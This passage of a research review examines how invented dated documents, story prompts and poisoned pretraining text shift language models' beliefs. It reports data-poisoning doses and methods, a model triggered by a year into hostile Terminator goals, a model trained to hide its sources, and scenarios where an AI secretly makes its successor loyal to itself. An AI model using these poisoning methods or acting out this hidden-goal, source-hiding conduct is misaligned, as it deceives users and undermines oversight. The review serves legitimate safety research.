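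If a model stores a claim with its date, its credence in that claim could depend on the year mentioned in the question. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, trained a model to use dates this way by putting a prefix such as "year: 2014" before sentences from news articles of 2010 to 2018. They then took questions that the model answered correctly for 2018, such as which team a footballer plays for, and changed the year in the prefix to each year from 2019 to 2029. The probability the model assigned to the 2018 answer fell as the year moved further ahead, and it fell faster for facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for facts that had not.

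This behaviour makes sense for claims about football teams, but in the Mars claim the year affects only whether anybody has found fossils, not whether Mars ever had life. A model that learned the 2045 entry as a true report from the future should therefore say that nobody has found fossils yet, but that Mars did have life. A model that tied the whole claim to 2045 might leave its present credence in Martian life at 0.6. Asking only whether anyone has found life would not distinguish the two models.

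Today's strongest models also change their answers with the stated date. *ViAdminShift* (2026) asked about Vietnamese wards (small local units) whose province changed in a 2025 reform. When the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025, before the reform, every model named only the old province in 80 to 100% of its answers on one set of questions. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 6% when the prompt gave no date. Smaller models show a similar sensitivity. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), four open models held both an older and a newer version of various facts, and a cue about time made the newer version more likely in all four.

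Training can also tie a model's behaviour to a year even when no training example pairs the two. According to the abstract that Schneier on Security reprints, Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it adopted the hostile goals of the Terminator in that film. The model presumably generalised from information about the films in its pretraining data.

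This is evidence about behaviour, not belief in a claim, but it affects how one should test a model trained on retrospective documents. The Mars claim might barely affect answers to ordinary questions but still appear in full when a prompt mentions 2045, so a researcher who tested only undated prompts could miss it.

### Experiments that vary the date

No published experiment seems to have trained copies of a model on the same invented claim, giving it a past date for one copy, a future date for another and no date for a third. The closest in setting may be *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), which teaches models to answer as if their knowledge ended in December 2035. Part of the training uses pairs of better and worse answers to questions about invented events. The better answer is that the event falls after the model's cutoff if it is dated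 2036 or later, and that the model has no record of it if it is an unfamiliar event between 2030 and 2035. This method rewards particular answers that treat 2035 as the past, so it doesn't show what a model would infer from documents alone.

*Time-R1* (2025) trained a model on invented news articles dated after its cutoff, between August 2024 and February 2025. The model had to predict the date of an event from a headline and summary. The researchers used invented articles so that no real news from those months could leak into training, then tested how well the model dated real news from the same period. They did not measure whether it had come to believe the invented events.

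The best-controlled comparison of dates concerns text in the prompt. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) showed models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each labeled with the date of its last revision and a supposed collection date. In one example, the 2024 version had the ice hockey player Jordan Harris in Columbus, and the 2025 version had him in Boston. The question was where Harris played on 16 July 2025, and only the revision dates mattered for answering it.

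The researchers swapped the two collection dates and changed nothing else. When the older version had the collection date that matched the question, five open models gave the correct, newer answer 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less often. Most of the drop remained when the researchers told the models to ignore collection dates. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects on the same kind of page, so stronger models may handle irrelevant dates better. In the open models, the effect was much smaller when both dates were far from the one in the question, so this result is a poor basis for predictions about 2045.

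Almost any change of date alters some of a model's answers, and a training experiment would have to account for this. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only the date in the system prompt, swapping one day between 2024 and 2026 for another, and tested six models on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the date should be irrelevant. In the median case, 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy moved by only about two percentage points because the switches largely cancelled out. A few changed answers about Mars would therefore mean little. Researchers would need to compare average credences over many questions, and to use several future dates so that the result did not depend on any one of them.

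## Future outcomes stated in the prompt

An invented future can also appear in a model's prompt rather than its training data. A user might paste in the Mars entry and ask about fossils, or ask the model to write such an entry. The model's weights stay the same either way, and the effect normally ends with the conversation. Experiments with such prompts therefore can't show what training would do, but some of them use a retrospective framing, which is rare in training experiments.

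### Stories about the 2022 Oscars

In *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about events in 2022. They ran the tests between April and June 2023, when they already knew the outcomes. Both models' training data officially ended in September 2021, so it supposedly did not include those outcomes.

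For the Academy Awards, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked who was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter reads out the same nominees, then announces the winner. Two assistants with separate accounts ran each prompt 50 times, for 100 trials in all. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model named the real winner:

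| Award and winner | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor, Troy Kotsur | 1 | 2 | 25 | 100 |
| Actor, Will Smith | 17 | 80 | 19 | 97 |
| Supporting actress, Ariana DeBose | 34 | 73 | 35 | 99 |
| Actress, Jessica Chastain | 0 | 0 | 13 | 42 |
| Picture, *CODA* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

GPT-4 did better with stories for every award. But stories could also make a model repeatedly name the wrong person. GPT-3.5 named J. K. Simmons best supporting actor in 83% of its stories and Olivia Colman best actress in 69%.

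The researchers also asked for monthly US inflation and unemployment. Both models refused every direct request but gave figures in stories. In stories where an unnamed economist lectured to students, the inflation figures were mostly wrong. The results improved when the story was a speech in October 2022 by Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, about the past year. GPT-4's unemployment figures then followed the real decline closely, and their range included the true rate every month.

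The model's inflation figures were much less precise. For October 2021, just after the training data ended, the middle 90% of answers ran from 2.5% to 6.25%. Each month's range included the rate consumers expected in a University of Michigan survey, but for eight of the months, only outlying answers matched the actual rate.

In another version of the speech, the prompt added that Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022. This was true and relevant, but it made GPT-4's figures for both inflation and unemployment less accurate. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes a similar problem. Adding news articles to prompts improved some forecasts but made others worse, for example because models relied on rumours or gave recent events too much weight.

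### Refusals and later data

Much of the apparent gain from stories comes from direct questions that the models didn't answer. For best actor, GPT-4 made no choice in 48% of direct trials and gave several names in 26%. It named one person in the remaining 26 trials and chose Smith in 19 of them (73%). Stories still did better, at 97%, but the gap is 24 percentage points instead of 78 when only single-name answers are counted. GPT-3.5 named one actor in only 17 direct trials and chose Smith every time, so its stories did worse by this measure.

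Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI discouraged ChatGPT from making predictions, because its rules restricted uses such as financial and medical advice. For example, GPT-4 refused to diagnose a user who described having a headache and blood in the urine, but when asked for a scene from a play about the same symptoms, it wrote a doctor who suggested an infection, kidney stones or cancer.

The story prompt must have affected which name GPT-4 gave, as well as whether it gave one. GPT-4 named one person for best actress in about 60 direct trials, and chose Chastain in only 13 of them, less often than Kristen Stewart or Colman. In the stories, Chastain was the most common choice.

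GPT-4's training data may also have included some of the winners. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training dataset, summarises OpenAI's description of GPT-4's data as mainly from before September 2021 "with trace amounts of more recent data". OpenAI left the details of the dataset out of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), so outsiders can't check what the more recent data was.

To test for such leaks, Pham and Cunningham asked the models for winning lottery numbers, the last four teams in the 2022 college basketball tournament and the highest-grossing films of early 2022. Both models failed, but a small amount of later text would be much more likely to mention Smith's Oscar than a lottery number. *Global-Liar* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were markedly less accurate on statements from after September 2021. Their knowledge of later events was therefore probably incomplete at best,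 but it could still have included a few famous ones.

GPT-4 named DeBose in 99 of 100 stories, even though she won for *West Side Story*, which opened in December 2021, after the model's training data supposedly ended. GPT-4 might have learned the result from later data, or it might have made a reasonable guess, since Rita Moreno had won an Oscar for the same role in 1962.

The prompts also contained later information. They listed the nominees, which the Academy announced in February 2022, leaving only five candidates for each acting award. The supporting actor list puts Kotsur first and the other four in alphabetical order, which may have been an accidental hint. But the direct and story prompts used the same lists, so the lists alone can't explain why the story prompts did better.

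In May 2024, the researchers repeated the tests on a version of GPT-4 whose training data ran to December 2023 and so covered the ceremony. When they asked directly about best picture, the model named *CODA* in 2% of trials, but in stories it named *CODA* every time. Since the result was already in the training data, the story format must have made the model more likely to report it, not better at forecasting.

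Pham and Cunningham argue that the models' lower accuracy in 2023 shows they were making real predictions at the time. This is plausible for best picture, where the accuracy of GPT-4's stories rose from 18% to 100%. It is less convincing for the three awards that GPT-4's stories had already got right at least 97% of the time.

### The same news in a question and a story

Later models refused much less often. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 questions about events in December 2024, and the four models failed to give a forecast in only 0.8 to 4.3% of cases. One prompt, a "premortem" set a year in the future, asked the model to explain how the event had happened, then how it had failed to happen, before giving a probability. This improved the average Brier score by 0.008 over a plain question,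 which was not statistically significant. Unlike the Mars entry, the premortem gave equal space to both outcomes.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, compared two kinds of prompt, a direct question and a story that settles on one outcome. Lu gave 12 models 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the models' training data ended. For each question, both prompts included the same summaries of recent news.

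The direct prompt asked for reasons and then a probability. The story prompt asked for a film script set on the day after the answer became known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock look back and say what probability their models had given. Lu ran each prompt five times per question, then repeated the comparison on 130 newer questions, collecting the news on the day each question opened to prevent leaks. These are the Brier scores for six of the models, using the median of the five forecasts (lower is better):

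| Model | Direct, 334 questions | Story, 334 questions | Direct, 130 questions | Story, 130 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.1352 | 0.1985 | 0.1375 | 0.1544 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1542 | 0.1842 | 0.1575 | 0.1693 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.1798 | 0.2689 | 0.1840 | 0.2676 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.1810 | 0.2345 | 0.1801 | 0.2687 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1883 | 0.1940 | 0.1765 | 0.2127 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.1923 | 0.1871 | 0.1929 | 0.1898 |

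The story did worse for 11 of the 12 models on the main set and for 10 on the smaller one. The exceptions were two Qwen models. DeepSeek-v3's stories scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

Lu also concludes that the models fell far short of human experts, but this compares the experts' median score across questions, 0.0225, with the models' average scores. The experts' average was 0.1573 on 157 of the 334 questions, slightly worse than o3's 0.1352 on the full set. This mismatch doesn't affect the comparison between the two prompts.

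But the two prompts differed in more than their framing. The direct prompt gave detailed advice on forecasting, such as starting from how often similar events happen. The story prompt limited the script to 150 words and required the forecasters' models to be "NEVER wrong". It also required the stated probability to be above 50% if the event happened in the script. Any of these differences could have lowered accuracy. Even with the story prompt, two Claude models were underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

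There is also a mathematical reason why a story might make a worse forecast. A question can get the answer "70%", but a story about the past usually has to say whether the event happened. Suppose that a model has a credence of 0.7 in an event and is well calibrated. If it reports 0.7, its expected Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Now suppose the model writes stories in which the event happens 70% of the time, and the characters are always certain of the outcome. Each story scores 0 if it matches reality and 1 if it doesn't. The chance of a mismatch is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, so the expected score doubles from 0.21 to 0.42. Averaging five such stories would bring it down to about 0.25. Lu's scripts included probabilities, so the increase in score there should be smaller.

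In both of these studies, the model made up the outcome itself, so they test how well a model writes retrospective documents, not how it responds to reading them. The results still matter for training because developers usually have a model write synthetic documents. Of GPT-3.5's hundred stories about the supporting actor award, 83 reported that Simmons won. A model trained on those stories would learn mostly from GPT-3.5's wrong guess, presented as fact.

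### A model trained to accept facts in its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger stated the outcome in the prompt, where their general model, described earlier, had learned to accept any fact placed in a special tag. Training changed the model's weights, but the facts used to test it appeared only in the prompt. Some of the facts tagged in training were true, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

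On simple questions about unseen facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000, so each tenfold increase beyond 100 facts added about ten percentage points. Adding documents about the same facts helped less. In a smaller test with 40 facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from 100 to 500 raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32. This suggests that the model was learning to trust the tag in general. However, the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower for false claims from other sources.

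The trained model was also more likely to keep asserting a false fact when challenged. After two challenges from a user, it still asserted the fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The researchers again used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false" in the models' activations, this time just after the models had processed the tag. These words were common in the original model when the fact was false and nearly absent when it was true. In the trained model, they were nearly absent in both cases.

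Claims about events after the cutoff lagged behind other claims because the model tended to attribute them to the prompt. The researchers counted this as a failure, but for most users it would be an advantage. If a model answers that "according to the document provided" there were fossils on Mars, the user knows to check the document.

The trained model didn't always name its source, even for future events. In one example, the tag stated that the actor Tom Hanks had retired in February 2026 to run a pottery business. When a user asked about his upcoming films, the model wrote in its reasoning, "I remember that in February 2026, he announced his retirement", and gave the pottery studio a name and a location that were not in the prompt.

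Replacing the single sentence in the tag with a news article or a policy document lowered the rate at which Qwen3-8B accepted the fact without citing the prompt from 0.77 to about 0.4. Models may treat a whole document as a source more readily than a bare statement. If so, a model might be more likely to cite the Mars entry when the prompt includes it in full than when the prompt reduces it to one line.

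The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for using the fact without mentioning its source. After this, the rate stayed at 0.69 or above for every format. They warn that this training may have taught the model to hide the source without increasing its belief in the fact.

After the main training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, accepted facts in the tag about 90% of the time, but it accepted them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. This is some evidence that larger models better track which facts come only from the prompt, though one model is too few to establish a trend.

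### Real and invented things

The real-or-fictional test mentioned earlier measured a side effect of this training. Sutradhar and Roger paired each invented thing with a real one of the same kind, such as the invented mineral orrenite with olivine, and the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. None of the invented things came from the training documents. The table shows the separation scores and the two averages behind each one:

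| Model | Separation | Average probability of "real" for real things | Average probability of "real" for invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.008 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | 0.620 | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| General model with tagged facts | 0.842 | 0.958 | 0.116 |

The second row averages 25 models, each trained on a different fact. Their confidence in real things held steady, so separation fell only because they more readily accepted invented ones. With famous fiction such as Hogwarts, separation fell much less, from 0.992 to 0.925 for the single-fact models and to 0.985 for the general model.

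This result bears directly on calibration because the correct answers are known. The averages in the table imply that, for the invented things, the original model's Brier score was at most 0.008 and the single-fact models' average was at least 0.12. However, the test reads only the probabilities of two words, without letting the model reason first.

The general model did better even though it trained on nearly 500,000 documents, about 50 times as many as each single-fact model. Having the fact in the prompt and mixing in ordinary conversations kept the false facts out of its untagged answers, and may have helped here too.

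The experiment didn't include a model trained on 10,000 documents about a true fact, so we can't tell whether the false claims caused the damage. Synthetic documents also present many unfamiliar names as real, which might teach a model to accept other unfamiliar names. If so, retrospective documents could do the same harm even when their author guesses the outcome correctly. Even if fossils are found on Mars, for example, the laboratories and the sceptic in the 2045 entry would still be invented.

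## Repeated false claims in pretraining

Finetuning results may overstate the effect of retrospective documents posted on the web, because these would reach a model diluted in a much larger pretraining corpus. The 20 million tokens of a typical synthetic document finetuning run would make up 0.0002% of a corpus of ten trillion tokens. Post-training might then weaken whatever the model had learned from them.

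Most of the evidence comes from security research on data poisoning, in which an attacker tries to influence future models by planting text on the web that developers might collect.

### Planted comparisons

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In one condition, 0.1% of the tokens promoted a chosen answer to each of 100 comparisons. Half of these compared products, such as HP and Epson printers, and the researchers picked the favoured brand at random. The other half were factual, and the favoured answer was always wrong (for example, that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest).

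The planted documents were short conversations in which a user asks for a comparison and an assistant gives the favoured answer. The researchers generated 50 questions for each comparison, trained on 40 and kept 10 for testing. If the comparisons shared the planted text equally, each got about a million tokens, or 25,000 for each training question. The conversations were usually only a few sentences long, so the models must have trained on each one hundreds of times.

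The models then went through finetuning on example conversations, followed by preference training. Neither stage contained planted text. The researchers counted how often each model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite answer on the held-out questions. After both stages of post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The paper shows the increases only in charts, where they reach at most about 25 percentage points. It gives no matching figures from before post-training, so we can't tell how much of the effect those stages removed.

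After post-training, the largest model gave the area of Texas as 121,500 square miles and that of California as 126,500 in answer to one question. The real figures are about 269,000 and 164,000. But the model may not have had much knowledge to overcome. These models were trained on only about 5% of the text normally used for their design, and the largest averaged 51% on a set of standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version.

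The product comparisons are closer to the Mars question than the factual ones are, because people disagree about printers and the web contains both opinions. But no later event will show which brand was better, so the experiment can't measure whether the change made the models less accurate.

### How much text it takes

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) repeated the product test with smaller doses and measured the effect before and after post-training. They trained separate models for each of three comparisons, including Boeing against Airbus. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights, and the planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of their training tokens.

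Each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the same share of planted text meant 20 times as many planted tokens for the largest model as for the smallest. The table lists results for these two sizes by the approximate amount of planted text. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often the poisoned model favoured the planted side than a clean model did.

| Planted tokens | Model size | Share of training text | Increase before post-training | Increase after post-training |
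|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before post-training, the effect seems to depend more on the amount of planted text than on its share of the training data. The three sizes in between fit the same pattern, and the effect levels off near 20 points after roughly one to three million tokens, close to the amount usually needed to implant claims through finetuning. Graf and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, whatever the size of the model or its dataset.

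If this pattern holds for much larger models, dilution alone offers little protection. Three million tokens would be 0.00003% of a ten-trillion-token corpus. However, the largest model tested was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so applying the pattern to a corpus that size means extrapolating by a factor of nearly 200.

Post-training removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the increase and the largest about 14%. With 20 test questions per comparison, the remaining increase of two or three points is hard to distinguish from noise. Zhang and colleagues found that the bias they introduced persisted after post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The two teams used different post-training data, and Zhang's team wrote its planted conversations in five chat formats,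 but nobody has tested which difference matters.

The planted text in the table labelled its speakers as user and assistant. Graf's team also tried the same questions and answers without labels, which is closer to the format of an encyclopedia entry. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, the unlabelled text raised the score by 18.2 points before post-training, but afterwards the score was slightly below the clean model's. This suggests post-training could largely remove the effect of plain documents. However, the researchers tested each model in the format of its planted text before post-training and in a chat format afterwards. Part of the drop may therefore come from the change of format, and the preference might reappear if the model were writing an article.

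Dilution matters more when the added text contains many separate claims. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), researchers mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million weights recalled almost none of the facts when the biographies made up 25% or less of its training text, and recall began to climb steadily only above 30%. At 20%, the model recalled almost nothing even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

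Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and it lowers its loss most by storing what it needs most often. At a 20% share, each invented person accounted for less than one part per million of the training text. In Graf's experiment, a single comparison accounted for ten parts per million even at the lowest dose, and the model only had to learn which of two names to prefer. The two results are therefore compatible.

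A thousand entries about fossils on Mars would probably affect a model more than one entry on each of a thousand open questions. The threshold falls as models grow, so a large model could learn claims that a small one would not. A developer who tested retrospective documents on a small model first might wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

### True and false versions of the same fact

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied how much of the text about a fact was false. They took already pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on texts about 52 well-established facts. Each fact had a plausible wrong alternative, such as Marseille for the capital of France or the tiger for the fastest animal. The false version appeared in 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the texts. The texts imitated news, encyclopedias, forums, social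 media and academic writing, and the corpus contained no ordinary web pages.

The researchers then asked about the facts in various formats and labeled each answer correct if it matched the true version, wrong if it matched the planted one, and ambiguous if it matched neither.

| Share of texts with the false version | Answers that gave the planted false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
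| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and about 64% at most |

According to the paper's abstract, over 55% of answers flipped when 50 to 100% of the text was false, but the detailed results reach that level only at 90% false text. The share of ambiguous answers typically stayed between 25 and 35%.

Among the unambiguous answers, the share that were wrong roughly matched the share of training text that was false. In the 3-billion-weight model with 10% false text, 8% of all answers were wrong and 64% were correct, so about one in nine unambiguous answers was wrong. If we assume that 30% of answers were ambiguous in the other conditions, the wrong share of unambiguous answers was around 43% when half the text was false, and 80 to 90% when all or nearly all of it was. This took at most about 12 million tokens for all 52 facts, even though the original pretraining must have included a huge amount of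 text about Paris.

The training also damaged the models. After 300 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model could still defend a false answer fluently, claiming that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. Beyond 1,000 steps, such explanations often broke down into repetition. Pretraining on a broad mixture of text wouldn't normally cause this damage, so the figures may not apply to a corpus in which the same texts make up only a tiny fraction.

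### Abrupt flips and credence

To follow a model's preference during training, Churina and colleagues used the difference

log p(correct answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

and recorded whether it was above or below zero. For long stretches of training, the preferences barely changed, and then many flipped within a short time. When all the text was false, a clear shift appeared after about 1,000 of the 12,000 steps.

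A recorded preference, like a rate of agreement, can reverse when the model's credence barely changes, for example from 0.52 to 0.48. The regular checkpoints were also a tenth of the training run apart, with extra ones early on, so a fast but gradual change could look like a sudden jump.

Counting flips would be a poor measure for a contested question. A model with a credence of 0.6 in past life on Mars already favours "yes". Training on the fossil entry could raise its credence to 0.95 without a flip, while training on an entry about sterile samples could cause a smaller change, from 0.6 to 0.45, that counts as one.

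The model with 3 billion weights may have become more confident in the false answers than its training text justified. The researchers took the last-layer score for the first token of the correct answer and subtracted the score for the first token of the false one. After training, the average difference was +3 to +4 with 10% false text, −1.5 with 50%, −4.5 with 90% and −7.3 with 100%. A difference of −4.5 makes the false token about 90 times as likely as the correct one. If the model had matched its recent training text, where false versions outnumbered true ones by nine to one, the difference would have been about −2.2. But the average covers facts that behaved very differently, and a few extreme ones could account for much of it.

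The steady rate of ambiguous answers is also weak evidence for Churina and colleagues' conclusion that false text replaces a belief rather than making the model uncertain. A model that gave Paris and Marseille equal probability would still name one of them, and the researchers would count that as a clear answer. They also counted some answers as ambiguous only because the formatting was bad. The result does show that the models didn't learn to express doubt, probably because none of the training texts expressed any.

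The researchers also looked for the layers where the preference changed, using a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers. When at least half the text was false, the preference changed mainly in the later layers, roughly 25 to 36 of 36. On the question about the fastest animal, the model favoured "cheetah" until about layer 26 and then switched to "tiger". Copying activations from a clean model into a single layer restored up to 56.8% of the correct preferences.

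This might mean that the model still represents the true answer internally and only its output has changed. The averages are weaker evidence for that than the cheetah example. In the middle layers, the average difference was close to zero, so neither answer had a clear lead. Even when only 10% of the text was false, the correct answers became clearly favoured only in the late layers, which may be where this method can first detect any answer.

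### Dose, stage and contrary text

The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison of their percentages:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Graf and colleagues | Churina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Pretraining from scratch | Pretraining from scratch | Continued pretraining of finished models |
| Planted share of the text | 0.1% | 0.001–0.1% | 10–100% |
| Planted tokens per claim (estimated) | About 1 million | 26,000 to 52 million | At most 24,000 to 240,000 |
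| Contrary text in the same training | Whatever the web contains | Whatever the web contains | 0–90% of the corpus |
| Later post-training | Two stages | One stage | None |

The 0.1% and 10% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all text and the second is a share of the text about one fact. Very few web pages compare HP's printers with Epson's, so the planted conversations may have made up most of the text on that subject that Zhang's models were trained on. As a share of text on the subject, their dose could have been larger than 10%. For Mars, too, it would be more useful to know what fraction of the text about past life on the planet is invented than what fraction of the whole corpus is.

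*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how different these two fractions can be. The researchers searched a large open dataset of Chinese web text for documents that shared long passages with news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. Such documents made up 1.64% of the whole dataset, but 3% to 24% of the documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions.

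### When the existing text is divided

Nearly all sources agree that Everest is taller than Mont Blanc, but text about life on Mars is divided, and much of it takes no side. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents that take a side, 600 for life and 400 against. A model that weights them equally would have a credence of 0.6 in life on Mars. Adding 1,000 copies of the fossil entry would make it 1,600 documents out of 2,000 and raise the credence to 0.8. If the corpus instead contained 100,000 documents stating a settled fact, adding 1,000 false ones would raise the model's credence in the false version to only about 0.01.

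The 2045 entry also reports a discovery that no genuine document can contradict until after 2038. Before then, a developer could add only text that describes the outcome as unknown or invents a different one.

The consistency of the competing claims matters as well as their number. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* tested both in its models trained on mathematics. When errors followed one consistent rule and were as common as correct solutions, models usually split the probability about evenly between the two. A model preferred the wrong solution in 72% of cases when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% of cases when 80% were wrong. These figures, too, are rates of preference, not credences.

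Scattered errors had much less effect. When each problem appeared with one correct solution and four different wrong ones, the correct solution made up 20% of the text but got 36% of the probability assigned to the possible answers. If the same applies to Mars, a set of entries that all describe the same discovery could outweigh a larger body of ordinary writing with many different arguments and partial conclusions. Part of this result may be specific to mathematics, however.

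A model might still learn to give invented text less weight if it could recognise it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a simple setting where this would help. Each training example contains two statements, which tend to be either both true or both false, so a model that recognises the first as false can predict the second better. The Mars entry would probably pass such a check, because its background facts about the planet and past missions are likely to be correct. An author's careful research would therefore make the model less likely to discount the invented part.

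The closest experiment on a contested subject is also by Waight and colleagues. They continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on news that the Chinese government had scripted. They then gave it ordinary post-training in English and asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. After training on only 6,400 documents, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

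For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date, and on a random sample of other Chinese web text. Both comparison sets also made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. When they asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web text answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country. The model trained on unscripted state news answered no and described China's system as a hybrid.

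This experiment shows that a modest number of one-sided documents can shift a model's answers on a disputed subject, and that the shift can survive post-training. It is not evidence about calibration, because judges only chose the more favourable answer, and an 80% rate could come from many small changes in tone. Llama 2 had also been trained on relatively little Chinese text before the experiment, so there was less existing text to counteract the new documents.

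The language of a set of documents can therefore affect how much weight they have. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur. It also finds that Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposing positions on Crimea, so a model's training text about a dispute can depend heavily on the source. The effects of training also transfer imperfectly between languages. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the scripted news was strongest in Chinese and in languages with similar writing systems. Churina and colleagues trained models on false facts in English and then asked about them in Russian. The models gave fewer correct answers than before, but more of the errors were ambiguous. If most of the invented entries about Mars were in one less common language, a model could have a credence near 0.6 when asked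 in English and a much higher one when asked in that language.

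## Documents about how AI systems will behave

Unlike text about whether Mars ever had life, text about AI can affect its own accuracy, because AI systems train on it and may come to act as it describes. For example, an encyclopedia entry "from 2045" might report that the AI assistants of the 2030s admitted their mistakes and let people shut them down. If a model trained on that entry learned to predict that AI assistants behave this way, and then did so itself, the entry would have helped bring about what it described.

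Informed people disagree about whether future AI systems will behave well, and researchers have trained models on invented documents about this question. These researchers call a system aligned if it acts as its developers intend, and misaligned if it pursues other aims, for example by deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

### Expectations that affect the outcome

Suppose a model gives a credence of p to the claim that it will act well in a certain kind of situation, and let r(p) be the share of those situations in which it does. The credence is calibrated when r(p) = p. For illustration, suppose that

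r(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

A model with a credence of 0.5 then acts well half the time, so it is calibrated. If documents about trustworthy AI raise its credence to 0.9, it acts well 74% of the time. It is now overconfident by 16 percentage points, compared with 40 if its conduct had stayed the same. Documents about treacherous AI could lower its credence to 0.1, and it would then act well only 26% of the time.

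The 0.6 in this formula is made up, and the experiments below can't be used to estimate the real value because they measure the model's behavior but not its credence. The effect is also limited to models trained on the documents. One model's expectations won't make other developers' systems behave better, so most of the overconfidence in a claim about AI in general would remain.

### Pretraining on good and bad examples

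Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. One model had ordinary training text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two had ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training tokens. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations chose a misaligned action, and in the other's they chose an aligned one. The synthetic documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots.

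The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training:

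| Training text | Questions matched to the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The matched questions are a weak test, because the models had read thousands of accounts of an AI facing nearly the same choice. The drop from 40% to 6% on the other questions is better evidence that the aligned documents taught something general. This fits the earlier finding that models can learn the general character of a set of invented documents better than the individual facts in them.

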